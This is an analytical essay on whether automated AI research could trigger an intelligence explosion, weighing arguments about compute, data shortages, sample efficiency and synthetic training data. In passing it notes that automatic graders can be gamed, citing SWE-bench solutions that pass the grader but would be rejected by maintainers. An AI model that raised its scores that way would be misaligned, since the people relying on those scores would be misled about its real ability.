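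The weak point is the assumption about experiments. Testing a new filter for web text on a small model probably does take less compute as training improves. But some questions concern the largest model a company can train, and testing them takes a large share of the company's chips however good its software is. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that near-frontier experiments have historically been important, and that deciding which to run may be the part of AI research that automated researchers find hardest. He added that a company can always choose to train smaller models, which gives it more attempts but sacrifices some final performance. He thinks companies have already been doing this, which would help explain why the price per token of the best models has risen so little since GPT-4.

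Patel pointed out to Greenblatt that many researchers in 2022 were trying to get language models to reason, yet the method that worked, RL on problems with checkable answers, came only after companies had much more compute. He asked why they had to wait if cleverness was enough. Greenblatt thought the same method might have given interesting results even on GPT-3 if researchers had set it up well. In his view, plentiful compute lets people get away with bugs and badly chosen settings. If he is right, compute was partly making up for a lack of skill, and very skilled researchers could manage with less, which suggests that skill and compute are substitutes. But nobody ran the experiment on GPT-3 at the time, so whether it would have worked is a matter of judgement.

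Greenblatt accepts that a software-only explosion would have to make up for the missing hardware. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and he estimates that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. He thinks today's methods could turn GPT-3's compute into a model about as good as the best of three years ago. From this, he estimates that five years of AI progress without more compute would need about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. His estimate takes the past rate of algorithmic progress as given. If many of those algorithms could be found only because compute was growing, eight years' worth of progress would be harder to achieve without that growth.

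### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, who teaches post-training and writes the newsletter Interconnects, is sceptical of an intelligence explosion for reasons that only partly concern compute. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that models are becoming central to building new models. But he thinks an intelligence explosion requires this loop to be closed, to bring bigger gains each time round, and to keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, so that in hindsight progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

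Lambert's first friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already lower a model's error on a fixed test, but that doesn't always make the model more helpful to users. The best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, he writes, over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills. He also recalls that automated machine learning caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job.

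Cunningham and colleagues model a version of this, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, and AI is good at improving only one. If each process uses half the compute, making one of them 100 times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by only about half. Progress is fast for a while and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other process.

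The second friction is that each extra agent adds less. One researcher can get a lot from three or four agents, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the judgement of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

The third friction is resources and politics. AI companies have to raise money, turn chips into revenue and decide which projects get compute, and people will keep making those decisions. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute to run their own experiments, though he says this friction is not large.

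Only the third friction and the point about experiment time belong to the synergy argument. The others are reasons to think that AI research will be hard to automate fully, whereas the calculations of *r* assume that full automation has already happened. Someone could accept all of Lambert's observations about today's agents and still expect an explosion from later systems that choose their own tasks well. Lambert thinks those systems will have the same problem finding enough work for thousands of agents, but he doesn't measure when.

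Greenblatt has replied to a different Lambert essay, *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects in 2025. That essay argues against AI 2027, a scenario in which automated AI research quickly leads to superintelligence. Greenblatt points out that the scenario already treats automating the engineering work as insufficient. It assumes a speed-up of about five times from systems that can do all the coding, where Greenblatt would guess three. It assumes a speed-up of 25 times only once AI matches the best researchers at the whole job, including messy work on data and the search for new approaches. In the scenario, getting from the first stage to the second would take about five years of ordinary human research. Greenblatt thinks three to ten years is more likely than thirty.

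Greenblatt also rejects the claim that companies would withhold compute. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance already falls by a factor of roughly 9 to 40 a year, depending on the task. If automated researchers made it fall much faster, they would save more compute than they used, and a company would have strong reason to let them continue. He admits that companies' reluctance to put all their compute into research today is some evidence that the returns are limited, but he thinks this could change after full automation.

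The point about incentives is good, but it shows only that companies would supply the compute if the researchers were making rapid progress. It doesn't rebut the version of the synergy argument about shortages, which is that the researchers could not make rapid progress with the compute available. Greenblatt's reply is stronger against the claim that human supervision will remain a bottleneck, since it describes systems that no longer need supervision. It doesn't answer the later essay's point that similar copies would duplicate one another's work.

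### Which side feedback into pre-training helps

Feedback from post-training into pre-training can strengthen the case for either a software-only explosion or the synergy argument, because data can enter the loop model in two places. If a post-trained model writes better text, and the next model trained on it reaches the same capability with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. This gain belongs to the core software loop, even though no one changed the learning algorithm. If the company instead gets better text from its customers, the gain passes through the wider economy and belongs to the middle term of the condition, along with the chips bought with revenue.

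Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, forecasting software progress largely means forecasting who or what will supply the data.

Patel and Greenblatt disagree about how much recent progress depends on human experts. Patel thinks a large part of it comes from an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that turns expert judgement into demonstrations and RL environments. He cites a press report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds such environments. Greenblatt thinks that researchers have mainly learned which environments to build, and that models now do much of the building. He also thinks newer collections of web text for pre-training are better than older ones mostly because of research on filtering, which needs chips but few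 human experts. He would count that improvement as an algorithmic advance.

Greenblatt also points out that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel answers that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Both points can be true because, in the economics that Cunningham and colleagues use, an input's share of spending shows the effect of having 1% more or less of it. The effect of losing it altogether depends on how easily something else can replace it. Greenblatt also considers a change much larger than 1%. He guesses that removing the last two doublings of expert data, leaving a quarter of it, would not make a huge difference. But his guess is about progress so far, and the software-only case also requires automated researchers to keep improving models with little new expert data.

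A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter agrees with Patel. The reader expects companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom RL environments covering every kind of knowledge work by the time AI research is automated, and gives the size of this effort as a main reason not to expect a software-only explosion. Presumably, automated researchers would have to improve on it from inside the data centre. But if models already do much of the work of building environments, much of that effort is part of the software loop.

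Finished models wrote worked solutions as training data for K2-Horizon, without needing customers. The software-only case would be stronger if a company's own models could keep writing data good enough to improve their successors. But the loop would still use compute, and on a fixed stock of chips, writing training data leaves less capacity for experiments.

If instead the useful part of the data is what only customers can supply, such as which answers they reject and which repairs fail in practice, the sceptics' case is stronger. In the illustrative calculation, a company that froze its chips but kept collecting data would add only 0.06 to its software loop of 0.7. It would also have to keep using chips to serve the customers who supply the data. A company attempting a software-only explosion might want to move those chips to research, but that would reduce the supply of data.

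Many real cases lie between these. A company can record customers' work for a year and then have models write thousands of variations on it. That loop needs nothing new from outside the company for a while, but nobody can say in advance how many rounds the old records will support. Automated researchers would also produce records of their own work, including the results of each experiment, so the company could get data from real use internally, at least for the skill of doing AI research.

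To settle the dispute, an experiment would therefore have to show that post-trained models improve the next pre-training run, where the new information came from, and whether the gains continued after the supply of outside information stopped.

### Acceleration with more than software

Both versions of the synergy argument are compatible with accelerating AI progress. If software and compute are complements, plentiful automated researchers make additional chips especially valuable, so companies have more reason to buy them.

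*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which discoveries in one make research in the others more productive. Higher output also funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere is enough to make growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

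The proviso about bottlenecks, however, assumes away much of what sceptics worry about. Cunningham and colleagues take the mathematics of their economic loops from this paper, and Basil Halperin is an author of both, so it is not independent support for their work. It does suggest that the software loop might need little help, since a small amount of automation in other research, such as chip design, could be enough to turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

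*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that feedback loops beyond algorithms could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times without superintelligence. 80,000 Hours expects these loops to take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for a software-only loop.

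## The case that broad ability must be learned through deployment, and the reply

The calculations of *r* do not show whether a system that excels at AI research could also run a factory or negotiate a contract. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks it would first need to practise those jobs outside the data centre.

### Practice, records and simulation

Reed doubts that models have a single general intelligence that rises with each generation. He thinks they get better at whatever developers give them a chance to practise. His evidence is that their abilities are uneven. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to practise law, and they lose at tic-tac-toe. As an example of how companies now add skills, he cites Mechanize, which describes each of its RL environments as a week's work by one engineer to fix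 one failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if RL produced broad ability, companies would have shown it by now, after more than a year of heavy investment.

That last step is weaker than the rest. A company may pay for a targeted repair because it is the cheapest way to correct a failure worth fixing, even if many such repairs together improve other skills. Reed acknowledges that Mechanize itself seems to expect this broader improvement, by analogy with pre-training, where training on more text began to produce general abilities around the time of GPT-2.

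Reed thinks that for most tasks, companies have no material for models to practice on. Code is unusual because a programmer's work consists of text, and programmers have published a great deal of it. In most other occupations, people have written descriptions, commentary and advice but left no record of the steps they took. Reed compares training on this kind of writing to training AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. He says Anthropic's Claude writes persuasively about the board game Dominion but is not great at playing it.

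One reply is that future models will be more sample efficient, meaning they will need less data to learn a skill. Today's models are very bad at this. Reed answers that greater efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data. He asks how well models would write code if the internet had never existed, and guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making up for its absence. He thinks most occupations now lack data in the same way.

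Zero is probably too strong. An apprentice who has read the manual learns faster than one who hasn't, and a model that has read every book on negotiation presumably starts with some advantage. Reed's point holds fully only for the parts of a job that nobody has written about and that other skills don't prepare a learner for. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a job those parts make up.

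Reed also doubts that automated researchers could create the missing practice through simulation. To train a model on simulated negotiations, the researchers would have to decide which attempts went well, and a model that does not yet understand negotiation is a poor judge. Automatic grading goes wrong even in programming. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. A company that trained a model against such a grader could raise the model's score without getting more usable work from it.

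His most speculative claim is that some of the information doesn't exist until people act. He takes this from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. A company finds out whether customers want a product at a given price by offering it to them. On this view, no answer exists before then, so a simulator couldn't recover it, however intelligent the simulator was.

But this limits people too. A newcomer to an industry doesn't know what its customers will choose, and often learns the trade anyway. So the market argument shows that a newly deployed system would make mistakes that only experience could correct, but not that it would correct them more slowly than a person would.

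Reed allows that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and having the workers wear cameras. He expects this to be so slow and expensive that it would still limit how fast AI improves. He also credits another researcher, Herbie Bradley, with the point that as AI takes over some tasks, the remaining ones may change, which would make records collected in advance out of date.

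### Research ability without broad ability

AI research is the only occupation whose real work is done in the data centre, so the software feedback loop could continue even if the models improved only at AI research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of a model's research ability raises its negotiation skill by 7%. After ten doublings, the model is about a thousand times better at research and twice as good at negotiating. Its research ability could accelerate throughout, and the company's tests would show rapid progress if they mostly measured research and similar skills. Reed calls this a Goodhart singularity, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

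Reed doubts that even the narrow loop would run quickly. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he said that researching new models also takes data to master. The article's examples include judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed suspects that AI companies would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that such delays would add up to several years.

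The TSMC example is irrelevant to a software-only explosion, which by definition runs on existing chips. The point about research judgement matters more, because automated researchers would need that judgement from the first day.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading developers. He told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce experts. To train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and there are few to hire. He also warned that building environments too quickly produces "slop". This is evidence about the period before automation, and it would apply afterwards only if automated researchers could not replace those experts.

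### Copies that pool what they learn

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, arguing that people are useful at work mainly because they keep learning there. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do almost any knowledge work.) A language model loses most of what a user has taught it when the session ends, and the user can only write better instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a longer set of notes.

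If researchers gave models this ability, called continual learning, companies could put copies to work throughout the economy. Each copy would learn its own job and, unlike people, the copies could merge what they had learned. In effect, one system would learn every job at once. Patel thought this system might soon become superintelligent without any further progress in algorithms, and called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

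Patel's explosion would not be software-only, because it needs jobs from customers and chips to run every copy. Reed's argument applies to models as they are now, while Patel's explosion can begin only after someone develops the learning algorithm that removes their main weakness.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described how the merging might work, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would send what they learned on the job back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches.

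He also gave reasons to expect diminishing returns from adding more copies. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suspects that the benefit follows a power law in the number of copies, so each doubling brings the same proportional improvement. If, for illustration, each doubling removed 10% of the remaining mistakes, going from a thousand copies to a million would remove about 65% of them. Removing 65% of the rest would take a billion copies.

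At that time, Patel also found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities could discover continual learning, a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. He has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026), he wrote that AI systems could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expects systems at least as good as the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030.

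### Learning algorithms and trained skills

Tom Davidson replies to the deployment view in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He agrees that trained models transfer poorly, but argues that the learning algorithms behind them can work across domains. A network trained only on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people can do string theory using a learning ability that evolved for hunting on the savannah.

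So automated researchers would need to find an algorithm that could become a good lawyer from about as much experience as a person needs, rather than train a good lawyer inside the data centre. Davidson suggests that they develop candidate algorithms on mathematics and coding, then see how quickly each one learns something quite different, such as World of Warcraft or a government's IT systems. They would repeat this until they found one that transferred well, using a few real-world tasks as a check.

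Reed anticipated this plan and argues that it would fail because automated researchers could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a diverse set of real problems to test them on. Davidson replies that people can already perform and check a vast range of tasks on a computer, and that plentiful AI labour would widen that range.

Not all of Davidson's examples support the claim he needs. AlphaZero moved between board games with exact rules and unlimited practice, which Reed says most jobs lack. Transformers moved to images and sound, but developers had to supply large datasets there too. These cases show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it can do so with little data. Human learning is the only example that shows both, and Reed counts it as evidence for his own view, because evolution tested that algorithm on a wide range of real problems. Davidson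 replies that evolution did not select for transfer to modern work, whereas AI companies would aim for it and measure it. I find Davidson's argument better, since mathematics and law played no part in that selection.

Davidson sees several ways automated researchers might help AI learn from fewer examples. They might find more efficient methods of training from scratch, though he is unsure of this because it is unclear how much language models' sample efficiency has improved. They might improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input without changing its parameters. In-context learning is already far more efficient than training, but he thinks it would have to store richer internal representations than words. They might also turn a few real examples into many synthetic ones, or find a new approach.

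Even an efficient learner needs some exposure to the job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Getting permission would be harder, because a firm's private data often protects it from competitors. He expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model that only the firm supplying the data may use.

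Davidson admits that deals for companies' data could fail. In his invented example, a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the company that held out can take $4 of that because the others cannot make a sandwich without it. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out, so they may never reach a stable deal. Davidson still guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to automate most work within a year of a software explosion.

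Davidson therefore agrees with Reed that AI systems would learn most jobs from real work. They disagree about how much real work the systems would need, and about whether automated research could accelerate before the systems got that experience. Learning from real work can be slow. In a case study that Transformer cites, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe self-driving cars as following a path similar to AlphaZero's, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. A more efficient learner would need fewer rounds, but each round on a public road could still be slow.

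### Where data could run short

Davidson uses Bradley's classification of three ways data can run short. The right-hand column gives Davidson's view of each during a software explosion.

| Shortage | What is missing | Effect during a software explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind the company already has, such as further coding tasks of the same difficulty | Not significant, because software progress means getting the same result from less data |
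| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills the data already covers | Slower progress once the data has to be better than the best human work |
| Coverage | Skills absent from the data, such as operating factory machines | Slower progress because nobody has written about newly invented research methods |

He is less confident about the period before that. There is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates good research judgement, and he concedes that models still seem to generalise only to a limited extent from what they learn through RL. If generalisation stays limited, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay its automation. His view on this point is close to Reed's.

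The quality problem arises at what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, the rough level of the best data that companies can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Companies have so far improved their data by moving towards this level, filtering out bad text and paying specialists. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Above the ceiling there is nobody to copy, so AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. He adds that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

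He calls the coverage problem the paradigm tax. He expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to make up for poor sample efficiency with speed, numbers and enormous knowledge, much of which comes from what people have written about current methods. A model learns what a transformer is from millions of tutorials, answers and programs, and the original paper is a tiny part of that material. When automated researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and adding a few papers to the next model's training data won't fill the gap. They might then fall below human level at using their own inventions. They could write a lot of varied text about each new method, but this takes compute, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing.

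A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests that this problem may come earlier than Davidson thinks. Research judgement has to keep up with a moving field, and a researcher who needs thousands of examples to absorb each new idea will always be behind. If so, human-like sample efficiency may have to come before the loop can accelerate, although the software-only view expects the loop to produce it. Davidson's partial answer is that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data, and that without people, AI systems could manage by constant checking and testing. He admits that this would slow progress substantially.

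### Whether the handicap grows

Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because they would slow every step by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, without a data shortage, the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take 4 months, and the step from there to superintelligence would take 1 month. If a shortage made each step 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

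The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap staying constant. The table starts from three equal steps of progress, each taking two-thirds as long as the one before.

| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Each step 50% longer | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Handicap compounds by 20% a step | 14.4 months | 11.5 months | 9.2 months |
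| Handicap compounds by 50% a step | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

In the last row, the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times as long as they would without the handicap, which exactly cancels the acceleration. If the handicap compounded any faster, each step would take longer than the last.

In the growth equation from Chan and colleagues, software (*A*) grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). A constant handicap divides that rate by a fixed number but does not change the exponent. A handicap that grows in proportion to *A*^*h* reduces the exponent to λ − β − *h*, so progress accelerates only if *h* is smaller than λ − β. With the average values Chan and colleagues use, λ − β is 0.39, so progress accelerates unless the handicap grows by more than about 31% with each doubling of software.

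With the median values in Forethought's earlier simulation, a much smaller handicap would cancel the acceleration. Those values are 0.3 for λ and 1.2 for *r*, which make β 0.25 and the difference between λ and β only 0.05. A handicap that grew by 3.5% with each doubling would therefore be enough. At that rate, it would take about twelve doublings to reach the 50% in Davidson's example. So even a handicap that he would consider modest could delay acceleration for a long time if it built up gradually rather than all at once.

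Davidson expects a constant handicap above the human-quality ceiling because no step there can draw on human data, so the loss is the same each time. Although every step lacks human data equally, constructing better data could still get harder from one step to the next. The historical estimates of *r* already include some increase in difficulty, since improving data has presumably been getting harder all along. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on whether the difficulty would rise faster above the ceiling than it did below.

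I see no strong reason why the handicap should compound where a computer can check an answer with little compute, as in mathematics and much of coding. Compounding is more plausible where a result takes months to appear, or where the judge has to understand more than the model it is judging. Each generation would then need tests that take longer or use more compute, on the same stock of chips. AI research includes both kinds of work. A company may learn whether it chose the right research direction only when it trains a large model a year later.

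Forethought also describes a more favourable possibility, in which data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. The historical trend would already include a small slowdown every year. These slowdowns would end once the data was above the ceiling, so *r* would rise. Davidson thinks a single drop at the ceiling is more likely.

The paradigm tax would probably grow at first. Existing text on mathematics and programming would still be useful after one new method, but less so after several, as research moved further from anything people had written about. This growth would stop once human writing was no longer relevant, and better learning methods would also reduce the tax. So I expect the tax to rise early in the explosion and later level off or fall. For AI research in the long run, that is closer to Davidson's constant case than to the compounding one. The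 early rise is still a problem for him, because it would come when automated researchers learn least efficiently, and they would need to make progress despite the tax to find the algorithm that removes it.

Davidson would be surprised if these slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long, but the paper doesn't measure how the handicap changes.

### Evidence on sample efficiency and transfer

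Both sides accept that people learn from far less data than models do. Patel estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions, which is between 50,000 and a million times as many. Davidson gives a similar figure of five to six orders of magnitude.

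Larger models would not close the gap. Patel uses the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper, a study of how a model's prediction error falls with its size and its data:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants (*A* and β are not the quantities in the growth equation). When a company divides its compute well between model size and data, the two fractions are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would make the first fraction zero, so the second could almost double without raising the error. Because the exponent on data is about 0.28, the model could then reach the same error with roughly a tenth of the data, which is a tiny reduction compared with the gap in data efficiency between models and humans.

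Patel concludes that people are on a different curve. This supports Reed to the extent that ordinary scaling will not produce the learner Davidson's plan needs. But another of Patel's points supports Davidson. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, so it is far too small to contain a trained model's parameters. Evolution must have supplied something more like rules for learning than knowledge. A very efficient general learner can therefore have a short description, and automated researchers might find one, though nobody knows how long the search would take.

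Companies can also do without human-like learning efficiency on common tasks. They can train a model once to prepare spreadsheets, at enormous expense, and spread the cost over billions of uses. This works less well for the parts of a job that differ between workplaces. In Patel's December 2025 essay, a biologist describes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replies that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that nobody would build a separate training process for each laboratory's slides and each small task after that, whereas a new employee picks up such tasks.

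Most accounts of how far skills learned through RL transfer cast doubt on the idea that broad ability emerges without being trained directly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from July 2026 or later, says that great efforts to make RL generalise beyond easily checked tasks have not yet had much success. It also says that, even within software engineering, models' judgement is worse than an intern's in many areas. Lambert's 2025 essay on Interconnects is a little more positive, saying that generalisation sometimes happens but is hard to track. These are informed opinions, not results from controlled experiments, which would train a model in one field and measure the change in others.

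Tests on real work also show a gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capability. None of the six met its standard for an employee, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch's work is mostly desk research about AI, which ought to suit these models better than running a factory would. Still, a pass-or-fail result does not show how close the models came or how fast they are improving.

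The best recent evidence for Davidson's side is about learning within a task. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar interactive puzzles and counts the actions it takes to solve them. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels and had become more efficient at learning to handle new environments. OpenAI's headline score of 99.9% came from a setup with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. On the foundation's standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

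This is the kind of in-context learning that Davidson hopes automated researchers will extend, and it counts against any claim that models can handle only what they have practised. But Astra had an enormous amount of training before it saw the puzzles, so we can learn little from the result about how efficient training itself is. The puzzles also give quick, reliable feedback inside a computer, while a new manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right.

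Patel now accepts parts of both positions. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from late November 2026, Patel (2026) still maintains that today's models are less productive at work because they lack some learning abilities, and that it is naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office jobs. But he no longer thinks those weaknesses will keep AI systems from taking over AI research.

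## Whether post-trained models improve the next pre-training run

Automated researchers would need a way to use one model's abilities to build a better successor. One way, which developers already use, is to have a finished model write, sort or rate the text used to train the next. Experiments show that this can raise the new model's scores considerably, and that part of the gain survives later post-training. In most of them, however, the finished model was larger or better trained than the new one, and hardly anyone has gone on to use the new model to help train another.

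### Rewriting, generating and filtering text

In rewriting, a model puts the contents of a web page into a clearer or more useful form. The facts come from the page, so the task requires competent editing but not expertise. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rephrased web text. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mixture. If the mixture included all the synthetic text, that text made up about 40% of it.

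Models can also translate text for pre-training. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA used a model to translate English documents into twelve Indian languages. NVIDIA kept only the translations that passed a quality check, some of them after a rewrite. Indian-language text, some synthetic and some natural, then made up 10% of a further 100 billion tokens of pre-training. In tests on the smaller model, larger shares of Indian-language text helped more, but with diminishing returns.

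A model can also write new exercises. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. NVIDIA also added several new collections of questions. For one, it extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had a Qwen3 model write a question about each statement, given its context. NVIDIA tested the collections by adding them to the data for short runs that trained partly trained models on about 100 billion more tokens.

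| Data added | Test | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on facts from Wikipedia | SimpleQA, as multiple choice | 40.2 | 50.2 |
| Legal texts and questions | LegalBench | 64.6 | 74.7 |
| Questions modelled on public benchmarks | GPQA | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| Questions modelled on public benchmarks | MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Questions modelled on public benchmarks | Mathematics (average) | 87.6 | 87.9 |

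These are large gains from a small amount of extra training, but they probably overstate how much the models improved in general. The benchmark-style questions are based on the training portions of public tests, and one of the legal collections has LegalBench in its name. NVIDIA kept the test questions out, so the models did not simply memorise answers, but they did practise the kind of question they would face. GPQA and MMLU-Pro both cover difficult science, yet the GPQA score rose by 11 points and the MMLU-Pro score by less than 2, which is hard to explain as a broad gain in scientific knowledge.

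A company that rejects synthetic text for pre-training may still use models to filter its data, because filtering, as in K2-Horizon, adds no text. Microsoft (2026) pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-generated data and chose not to use synthetic data. DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft strikes out on its own* links this choice to the company's worry about what a model inherits from the model that taught it. But according to Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*, the company still used models to help classify the quality of the pre-training data and write captions and metadata for it, and it used synthetic data in post-training.

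The leading recipes differ on whether models should write pre-training text. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question, a comparison of two large models that are identical except that only one was trained on synthetic text.

### Reasoning data before post-training

Developers used to teach step-by-step reasoning mainly in post-training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether the same kind of material does more good in pre-training. (The "synergy" in their subtitle is between stages of training, and has nothing to do with the synergy argument.)

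They trained four models of 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. One was trained only on ordinary web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers. One model's questions came from a varied collection of 336 billion tokens, another's came from a smaller collection of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long chains of reasoning, and the third's came from both. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the smaller collection. The second set of tests was harder, so the two columns below are not comparable.

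| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average after pre-training | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, carefully chosen | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large and varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Even with twice as much fine-tuning, the model without early reasoning data still scored below all the others. The researchers then applied RL to two of the models. The one with both collections averaged 56.7%, and the one with neither averaged 37.9%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, they scored 45.2% and 12.3%. The gap on GPQA was only 3.5 points, and both models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give.

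Adding the small collection to the large one did not change scores immediately after pre-training, but it raised them by about 4 points after fine-tuning. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* gives a mathematical account of such delayed effects. In that account, varied and well-balanced pre-training data creates abilities that stay hidden until post-training activates them, while too much fine-tuning data can damage the structure that pre-training built. The experiments by Akter and colleagues fit this account. When they doubled the fine-tuning data using the large, uneven collection, the average score barely changed and the mathematics score fell by 5 points.

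Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot fully replace early reasoning data. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the models that got reasoning data early also saw much more of it. The early data came to 200 billion tokens, while the fine-tuning set had 4.8 million examples. Even with twice as many examples, each would have to average about 21,000 tokens to match that in one pass. The experiment shows that a normal amount of fine-tuning doesn't make up for 200 billion tokens of earlier reasoning data. It doesn't test the effect of training on 200 billion tokens of reasoning data at the end.

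The large collection, a public NVIDIA dataset, also came from stronger models. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes another model trained on it, reports that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated the examples. The 8-billion-parameter students were therefore learning from much more capable systems, and part of the gain from early reasoning data came from those systems' skill. A company already at the frontier has no stronger models to learn from.

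Developers have adopted the idea anyway. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training includes examples in the style of fine-tuning data for code, science and general questions, and NVIDIA credits research led by Akter for the decision. The mixture in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) goes further, with fine-tuning examples and other specialised material from NVIDIA making up 12.7% of its roughly 23 trillion tokens. This material contains only about 600 billion distinct tokens, so the model trains on each one nearly five times on average.

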